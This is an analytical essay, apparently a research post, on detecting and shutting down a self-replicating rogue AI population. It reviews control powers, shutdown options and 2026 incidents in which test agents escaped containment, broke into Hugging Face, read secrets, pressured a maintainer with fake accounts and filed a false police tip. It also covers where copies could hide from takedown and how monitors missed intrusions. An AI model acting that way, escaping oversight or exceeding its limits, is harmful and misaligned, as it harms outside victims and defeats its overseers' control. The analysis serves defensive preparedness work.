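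A different reply is that self-spreading attacks are old and defenders know how to handle them. Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), made this argument in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a blog post published about ten days before Amodei's essay. He notes that such attacks go back to the Morris worm of 1988 and says that defending against even the fastest ones does not require AI. Hutchins has more standing than most on this point because he stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. He registered a web address that the worm checked before running, and it shut itself off whenever that address answered.

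WannaCry also shows the weakness in his argument that known defences would work, which is that defenders against worms have often failed to use them in time. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but the worm still disrupted hospitals across Britain because many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry had an off switch, which the copies of a rogue AI would be unlikely to have.

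The sceptics are probably right to doubt that a rogue AI population will take over the whole internet by September 2027. But a few thousand copies on badly maintained servers would be enough for a population to last for years, and most of the sceptics' objections do not address that possibility.

The sceptics' opinion also matters because people like them will read the first reports of a rogue AI. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Johnson that the summer's hacks deserved serious attention but that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". A security team tired of such arguments will need strong evidence before telling a government that it has found a rogue AI.

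### Why an early population might get little attention

The first copies of a rogue AI that people notice may look like ordinary malware. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 September an investigation attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. RubyGems had not confirmed this a few days later, according to 字母榜. If the attribution is right, people knew of the attack for about four months before anyone publicly identified the attacker as an AI. A rogue population that doubled every ten days would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. It would probably run short of suitable machines well before reaching that size, but even 400-fold growth would be a serious setback for defenders.

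An early population might also do little harm. Copies that steal some computing power and send a few scans would slow their victims' machines and raise their electricity bills, which is less harmful than many crimes police already don't pursue.

Recognising a rogue AI has become harder in recent months because human criminals now use similar tools. On 30 November CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out a break-in. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) lists Artex, PentAGI and HexStrike among them. CISA found that the frameworks use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets.

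A rogue AI's attacks would leave much the same traces as other automated attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) lists sudden bursts of traffic, failed requests that change within moments and several new accounts within seconds among the signs of Artex. These signs come from an AI agent working quickly, whether or not a person started it. Suppose that one in 1,000 automated break-ins came from a rogue AI population, and that investigators found no trace of a human operator in 90% of those and in 10% of the others. A break-in with no trace of an operator would still have less than a 1% chance of coming from a rogue AI. Investigators would have to work through more than 100 such cases to find one, which few police forces would do.

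People may also get used to alarms about rogue AI. In October the commentator Gary Marcus published a piece on AI agents and American banks that also drew on reports of other cyberattacks. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, argues that pieces like this blur fact and fiction to raise fear. Such fear may raise the priority of everything to do with AI for a while. But if most of the alarms turn out to be about ordinary criminals, officials could treat the first real rogue population as another case of ordinary crime. Many companies already think the subject has little to do with them. Executives told Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, that the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced AI, though they still saw those cases as a warning.

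Both cases can be right about different stages. Before anyone identifies a population as rogue AI, it would probably be a lower priority than ordinary malware. Afterwards its priority would jump, at least in the countries where it was spreading, and could be higher than any criminal group has ever had. The period between the first sighting and the identification matters most, and it could easily last months.

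### What agencies have prepared for

Before the incidents of 2026, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that governments should develop emergency protocols for an autonomous AI that human oversight fails to constrain.

The American government's main step on rogue AI so far is a set of ten voluntary practices from October. CISA wrote the document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), with NIST (the federal standards agency) and the NSA. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing the isolated environments in which companies test models. The practices cover preparation, detection, response,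 recovery and reporting. They include restricting the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, building ways to stop agents quickly, and notifying the government of incidents.

These practices are clearly about rogue AI, not criminals. They apply to a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies count an action as instructed if the operator told the agent to take it, or if an attacker did, for instance through a hidden instruction in a web page.

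This definition covers how a rogue AI population might start, but not the population itself, because it assumes an operator who set limits and can restore them. A rogue population has no such operator. The definition also fits badly if someone deliberately tells an open-weight model to spread and then loses control of it, because the spreading was instructed. That is one of the likelier ways for a population to begin, and the person responsible would be unlikely to consult voluntary guidance first.

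The practices also do little to settle priority. NIST, NSA and CISA want each organisation to set its own criteria for how severe an incident is, and they list severity scores as future work. A common scale would help officials decide whether a report needs a routine reply or an immediate call to the White House.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism seems mostly right. Developers should create a channel for reports from outsiders and coordinate with the parties their agents affect, but a hospital that finds a strange program on its servers may have no idea which developer to call. If the rogue population runs an open-weight model, there may be no developer who can help. The first people to see a rogue AI population would probably be the owners of the machines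 it took over, and guidance for AI companies does not reach most of them.

The measures that do reach them are aimed at criminals who use AI. On 30 November the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help businesses, utilities and local governments defend themselves. Caputo (2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*) reports that the campaign involves all 55 FBI field offices, draws on CISA and the NSA, and runs until 1 March. Its six themes include protecting the passwords and keys that programs use to log in, finding malicious code in software updates, and keeping services running during an attack.

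The FBI's alert of 5 December is about criminals too. In it, the FBI warns of largely automated attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, and lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks. It recommends automating basic containment, such as cutting off an infected system or cancelling stolen passwords, and having staff review it afterwards.

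Such advice would help against a rogue AI too, because a cancelled password stops human and AI intruders alike. Countershift also aims to put victims in touch with the FBI faster, which could help someone connect similar break-ins sooner. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos told Zurier that the response was late, and that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while there is still time to act. Companies would need the same kind of warning about an early rogue AI population.

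But the same campaign could also delay recognition of a rogue AI. Agents and analysts who spend the winter investigating criminals with AI tools will tend to attribute a rogue AI's activity to such criminals. They will also be busy, since recent reports describe attacks on the Treasury, the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI itself.

A 90-day campaign is also a poor model for removing something that can regrow from a single copy. Visible harm makes a threat a higher priority, so its priority tends to fall as the response succeeds, as TrickBot's did after the election. If defenders removed 99% of a rogue AI population, the remaining 1% would do little damage, and investigators would have to weigh pursuing it against responding to the next ransomware attack.

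Governments can keep working on a problem after most of the harm has gone, but they usually need a separate budget and organisation to do it. When they set out to eradicate polio in 1988, the disease was paralysing about 350,000 people a year. They have since cut cases of the wild virus by more than 99%, and the programme to eliminate the rest has recently cost around a billion dollars a year. No government has announced anything comparable for rogue AI.

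## Who could switch it off, and by what means

Even a government that has made a rogue AI its top priority needs someone who can stop the machines running the AI, and who can do that depends on where the copies are. A developer can shut down its own service within minutes, but no company or agency can shut down a few hundred thousand television boxes running copies in private homes.

### Four places where copies could run

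The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that defenders have already located the copies.

| Where copies run | Who can stop them | What they need to know | How fast | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own model service | The developer | Which accounts or internal jobs the copies use | Seconds to hours | Customers, if a whole model has to stop |
| Rented cloud machines | The cloud host | Which customer account or machine | Minutes if the host agrees, weeks if it takes a court order | The account's real owner, if it was hijacked |
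| Privately held hardware | The owner, or police with a court order | Which machine in which building | Hours to weeks | Anyone who relies on the machine |
| Hijacked consumer devices | Each owner; in part internet providers, manufacturers and police | The internet address of every device | Weeks to years | Households that lose a device or their connection |

If copies do their reasoning on the developer's own model service, the developer can close the accounts they use or stop the model altogether. OpenAI, for example, has built an internal system for halting jobs. Closing a few accounts harms almost nobody. But if the developer can't tell which accounts belong to the population, it has to either leave them open or cut off every customer of that model. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building ways to stop their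 systems in an emergency, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

These controls work only on copies that the developer runs. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but it defined a full shutdown as covering only models under the developer's control. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* renewed the call for a kill switch after the incidents of summer 2026. Such a switch could stop an escape in progress, but not copies that had already left.

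A cloud host can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms without asking a court, and hosts do this every day to customers who send spam or don't pay. They have more reason to hesitate if the account belongs to a real business, because suspending it could also take down the business's website and records. Hosts could also make it harder for copies of a rogue AI to rent machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks by cloud providers, online financial services and freelancing websites. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

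On privately held hardware, such as a server in a university or a company's basement, the owner can shut the machine down. Most owners would probably agree to once convinced it was necessary, though a hospital might need days to move patient records first. If the owner refuses or can't be found, officials could try to have the electricity cut, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. They think officials would most want a power cut if the AI were moderately dangerous and ran on identifiable hardware. If the company involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown would be through the courts.

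A power cut might not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator disconnect large new data centres during a power shortage, but its aim is to free up electricity, which it achieves even if the data centres keep running on their own generators. To stop a data centre that has backup power, the authorities would need someone inside the building, who could turn off the servers directly.

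No single party can switch off all hijacked consumer devices. An owner can unplug a device but seldom knows it is infected. An internet provider can identify the customer and disconnect the household, which may also cut off its telephone. A manufacturer can send a software update if it still supports the device. Police can sometimes delete a program with a court's permission, as the FBI did with the PlugX malware. All of this takes time to arrange, and the AI population could keep growing meanwhile.

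Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also rated how ready the technology for controlling AI hardware was in 2025. They gave monitoring and restriction at data centres their highest rating, meaning that there are no technological hurdles. They gave the same measures for consumer computers their lowest rating, meaning that the technology lacks even working prototypes.

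### The cost of computing

Rob T. Lee replied to Amodei that somebody has to supply or pay for an AI swarm's computing, which gives defenders a means of control they lack over botnets. Ordinary botnet software needs so little computing power that it runs unnoticed on a camera, whereas a capable AI model needs an expensive chip for as long as it is working. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), Lee writes that the doom scenarios deserve an investigation, although he wants people to get back to the security work in front of them.

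Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month. If every copy needed its own chip, 10,000 copies would cost $14.6 million a month. One chip can serve several copies at once, so the real figure might be a tenth of that, but even $1.5 million a month leaves a trail of payments that investigators can follow.

Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he says we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Lee and Ladish could both be right if they have different kinds of population in mind, so it helps to test the argument on each kind.

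Lee's argument about hardware still applies to a rogue AI that runs an open-weight model, even though no model provider can cut it off. The owner of a rented chip can still shut off a copy running on it, and somebody has to pay the rent.

Using hijacked chips, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, also avoids paying for computing, and real attackers have started to look for something similar. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models to hijack and recruited other agents into a scheme to mine cryptocurrency. In such cases the victim pays, so defenders can no longer count on somebody refusing to pay and have to rely on the victim noticing. This is a weaker safeguard but still useful, because a company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a chip usually checks what it is doing.

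Small models on cheap devices are the hardest case for Lee, because nobody is paying for the computing in a way that would prompt them to check it, and the owner of a $55 television box is unlikely to inspect its processor. But such cheap hardware also limits what the copies can do. The Anthropic researchers estimate that the whole Kimwolf botnet had about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, which anyone could rent for about $58,000 a month at $2 an hour each. A copy running at the 0.39 tokens a second that they measured would need three days to write 100,000 tokens, so a population on these devices would give defenders more time than one in data centres.

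Lee's argument therefore holds best for the most capable copies, which need data-centre chips. It will probably weaken over time, because each year's small models can do what only large ones could do before. If small models improve as fast as the Anthropic researchers project, defenders will soon be able to rely on computing requirements only to keep the strongest models off household devices, not a whole population.

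### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Defenders had no such hold over Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets of hijacked household devices. Aisuru consisted mainly of routers, cameras and video recorders, and Kimwolf mainly of Android television boxes. In late 2025 Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, measured a flood of traffic from them at 31.4 terabits a second, then the largest on record.

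From October 2025 Black Lotus Labs blocked traffic to more than 550 of the botnets' control servers. In December Kimwolf lost its control domains to takedowns at least three times, but its operators restored control each time. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, a network that rented out the internet connections of ordinary homes, and said this had cut the number of devices available to the network by millions. Kimwolf had spread largely through such networks, so Google's action also closed off a route to new victims.

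In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. They seized domains and servers that the operators had used to send commands, but the seizures didn't remove the malware from infected devices. The cheap television boxes among those devices rarely get security updates, so someone else could probably take over many of them.

A rogue AI population on the same devices would be harder to stop, because it would have no control servers to seize. Seizing servers is becoming less effective even against ordinary botnets. Trend Micro warns that AI can now replace a seized control server in a few minutes, a job that used to take expertise.

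Aisuru also gave internet providers a reason to help. Many of its devices were in American homes, and its attacks sent so much traffic that they slowed the connections of the providers' other customers. A provider would have less reason to spend money on disconnecting an AI population that sent little traffic, so governments might have to pay for the work or require it by law.

### Who could give the order

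No single American official can order developers, cloud hosts, private owners and internet providers to act. The president can direct federal agencies and send Cyber Command against machines abroad. CISA can issue emergency directives, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. The FBI generally needs a warrant before it can change anything on a private computer. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communications during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers the internet, and it's doubtful that software no state sent could count as a threat of war.

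Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism seems fair. A law naming a responsible official would prevent some argument in a crisis, but the official would still need to know where the copies were and whom to call at each company.

Other governments have partial powers to switch off rogue AIs, by different means. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That would work well on a model the company runs itself, but withdrawing an open-weight model does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. China's government has more direct control over its networks and cut off most internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months from July 2009. The UN Security Council could in principle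 order every country to act, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order.

The lack of a common authority is already a problem for AI agents that are working as intended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers of deployment. If one organisation governs every agent in a system, it can reach all of them. If several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can reach them all. On the open internet there is no central authority, and control depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

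So no party could enforce a shutdown across organisations. A bank could switch off its own agents and ask a supplier to do the same, but it couldn't make the supplier comply or quickly check that it had. A rogue AI population would be even harder to shut down, because there may be no organisation responsible for any of its agents. Even on the open internet, Reid and colleagues assume that at least one agent in an interaction has a responsible organisation.

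Barnett and colleagues write that in an emergency, governments would need to be able to find the hardware a rogue AI runs on, slow its spread and shut it down. Governments would also need circuit breakers for systems such as stock markets and power grids, so that a failure in one place does not spread. The authors consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres. They are unsure whether a shutdown is technically possible for one that has spread widely across personal computers, and they suggest research into electromagnetic weapons, cyberweapons and cutting off parts of the electrical grid. The list does not cover which official in which country could order these measures.

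In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, call for dedicated teams and resources, supported by legislation, to be in place before a malicious AI escapes human control. They also want an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. They worry that developers train AI models on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious behaviour, and they compare this to handing an adversary the war plans. If they are right, governments should keep some of their preparations secret, which would make those preparations harder for outsiders to judge.

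### A rehearsal in Washington's terms

RAND has tested how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. About 50 people, roughly a third of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior national security advisers.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

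The players first struggled because the right response depended on the culprit. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI had, and they could hardly do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

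In every run, the players wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but they did not know which systems those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They thought the government had a poor ability to carry one out. The companies that make and operate the systems would have to cooperate, and some are abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a software switch might not work once an intruder controls the software. Others worried that putting such switches in many ordinary products could create security and civil rights problems.

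The players also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and they indicated that the United States had not thought enough about the problem to write one. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, which the two governments have since agreed to set up.

In the script, the agents had already spread through the world's digital systems, so it is unsurprising that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their complaints about missing plans and powers are stronger evidence, because some of them had held senior government posts and would probably have known if a plan existed.

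### Three extreme options

The players' ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, later examined the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, on the assumption that the AI is spreading worldwide and is about to cause a catastrophe.

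The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics below. A pulse at more than 75% of peak strength covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If a tenth of it had to be covered, the number of explosions would be

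15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so the number may not be the main obstacle, although it would also need suitable designs and enough missiles. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulses could still wreck power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear states would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

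Vermeer's second option is to shut down the global internet, and he considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other | Nearly all the largest backbone companies at once | Most are probably outside the United States |
| Shut down the root of the domain name system, which translates web addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them American | Stored records keep many lookups working for about a day |
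| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Too many alternative connections |

Of the ways to disrupt the internet, disabling the domain name system would be the easiest for Washington, because the organisations that run its root servers are all in the United States or in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But people depend on web addresses more than software does, so Vermeer doubts that losing them would do much to stop a capable AI. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but some connections would remain.

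All three methods would severely damage finance, public safety and the supply of essential services, and none would delete any copies of the AI. They could only slow its spread and make it harder for the copies to coordinate. Defenders would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet, which they normally use for this.

A shutdown within one country is more realistic. Iran, for example, cut off nearly all of its internet access for much of January 2026. A government could do the same to slow an AI's spread across its borders, but this would greatly harm its own population, and copies already inside the country would keep running.

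The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would try to find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Either would have to be good at breaking into computers, and a program that spreads through other people's machines without permission could easily become a second emergency. Vermeer also suspects that restrictions strong enough to keep a hunter under human control might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

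However, a government could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take its computing power from scattered, defended devices. This large advantage is a version of Lee's argument about the cost of computing, and it is probably the best reason to expect defenders to win a long contest. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, although they are still highly speculative.

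None of the three would suit the population that seems most likely to appear first, a few thousand copies doing modest damage, mainly by raising their victims' electricity bills. No government would black out a continent to stop that. Vermeer thinks that even in a catastrophe, cutting power to a particular data centre or region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if defenders knew where to aim. He urges governments to agree with their partners on coordinated local and national responses before a crisis, because action by one country at short notice would probably not be enough.

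## How the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were detected and stopped

Nobody has had to use any of these measures against a rogue AI population. The nearest tests are several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents interfered with systems outside the organisation running them. Someone could always switch these agents off, so they were not a rogue population in the sense used here. But people still had to notice what the agents were doing, decide that it was serious and stop it, and some incidents have records of how long each step took.

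### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the leading online library of AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of them impossible to solve, and intended each agent to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

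In August OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet against OpenAI's rules | An OpenAI team noticed at about that time, but the warning had little effect |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
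| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found an intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network again | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
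| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June, the staff on call already knew that the agents were passing messages through an internal service and using it to reach other machines. They could have stopped the test without losing much, but they didn't think they needed to. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the failure didn't know that agents had been passing messages through it. OpenAI therefore had the important facts three weeks before it acted on them, but they were split among different people.

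OpenAI's repair in early July resembles the botnet takedowns described earlier. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, which also wiped the message board, and cancelled the agents' passwords. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and testing resumed the next day. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had found another route to the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had closed one security hole but was still running agents that could find others and had a reason to look.

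Hugging Face also missed early signs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's own account, in which several security tools raised alarms, but their priority was too low for anyone to connect them during the attack. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access and less than two and a half days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

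Hugging Face's investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Defenders against a rogue AI population could easily meet the same refusals, so they would benefit from having a model ready to run themselves.

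Hugging Face could expel the agents but could not shut them down, because they were running at OpenAI. Some of them spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's network instead. Hugging Face's defences may not fully explain the drop in activity, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July and could not determine why.

On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The company moved faster once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 stores the agents had used for messages.

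The two companies connected their investigations partly by luck. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was the attacker. A rogue AI population would have no company behind it to contact the victim.

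Finding every running version of the model took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. The company had missed it for six days even though it was searching its own computers, with full authority over them and the world's press watching.

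### The intrusions Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to the security company Rescana, the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day after finding suspicious logs. It confirmed three intrusions on 24 July and began notifying the victims on 27 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third victim.

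Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April. The State of AI reported that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. So for about three months, neither the company running the agent nor most of the victims knew what had happened.

A contractor had built the tests and connected them to the real internet by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it was offline. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found the intrusions only afterwards, in the logs. In one case, the model itself stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same log, it usually kept attacking.

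The first search, of about 141,000 logs, missed a fourth intrusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August, while collecting logs to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four intrusions and no others as serious.

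Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion by its own model, even though it had a record of the model's actions. Defenders searching for copies of a rogue AI on strangers' machines would have no such record. But they might search harder than Anthropic did, because Anthropic had no particular reason to suspect a problem until late July.

On 30 July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, it revised this explanation, concluding that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. One of the new monitors that Anthropic tested on the old logs would have missed the worst of the three incidents the company studied in depth, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which watch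 agents live and block harmful actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

### A British test and a false tip

In July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, with the usual safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted. It reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the report came at most five weeks after the first unwanted action. That is fairly quick compared with the other cases, but the institute is a government body that specialises in this kind of behaviour.

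The Philadelphia case involved a much weaker model and a much smaller act. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

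This case may be the closest of them to an early sighting of a rogue AI population. The police received a false tip that was a direct trace of an AI agent's activity. They reasonably treated it as junk, because people send them plenty of false tips and this one did no visible damage.

### Where the time went

| Case | First unwanted action | Discovery | Disclosure | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
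| Attack on Hugging Face | May inside OpenAI, 11 July at Hugging Face | Partly in late May, fully on 20 July | 20 July to the victim, 21 July to the public | About 10 weeks until OpenAI understood it |
| Three Claude intrusions | April for the earliest | 23–24 July | From 27 July to victims, 30 July to the public | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | After 31 August to the public | About 7 months |
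| UK institute's test | July | By 4 August | 4 August | At most 5 weeks |
| Philadelphia tip | July | About two months later | 9 October to the public | About 2 months |

These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because the table can include only incidents that somebody found. About four months passed before anyone publicly attributed the RubyGems attack to AI agents.

An OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet on 26 May, and the company began stopping the tests 54 days later, on 19 July. If the agents had been copying themselves and their population had doubled every ten days, it would have grown about 42-fold in that time.

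People acted within hours or days of understanding what was happening. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious logs, and OpenAI stopped its own on the day of the first alert it took seriously. This fits the earlier guess that stopping a rogue AI would become a much higher priority once someone identified it. Almost all of the delay came from failing to notice the agents or to see why their behaviour mattered.

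### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models in August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, said that the company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold and that the work had come at significant cost. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause whatever set off an alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would probably have required the staff on call on 27 June to stop the test, provided that somebody had classed the alert as serious.

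A second pause followed within a month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A similar discovery in May had led to almost no action. OpenAI had clearly become more willing to act, although its agents were still escaping containment.

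The company also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a large improvement on July, when stopping everything took days. But most of that delay came before anyone gave the order, so better monitoring should help more. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already had monitors of this kind but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's estimate may be a little optimistic, since it improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

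After the October disclosures, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes some tests less realistic, but it removes the route most of these agents used to reach their victims.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to make up for the damage by providing $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and releasing the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

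These measures show that AI companies will give up time and money, at least for a few weeks, to stop agents they have lost control of. The companies had strong reasons to do so, including lawsuits, a Senate hearing and the risk that the next victim would be a hospital or a bank. A company with no connection to a rogue AI, such as a cloud host with a few infected customers, would be under much less pressure.

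### What outsiders could check

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research unusually good access. Three investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 logs of the agents' reasoning and actions. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which ended on 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own network the following week or the company's response. The account of who noticed what inside OpenAI, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from the company.

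METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some decisions about editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The logs were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

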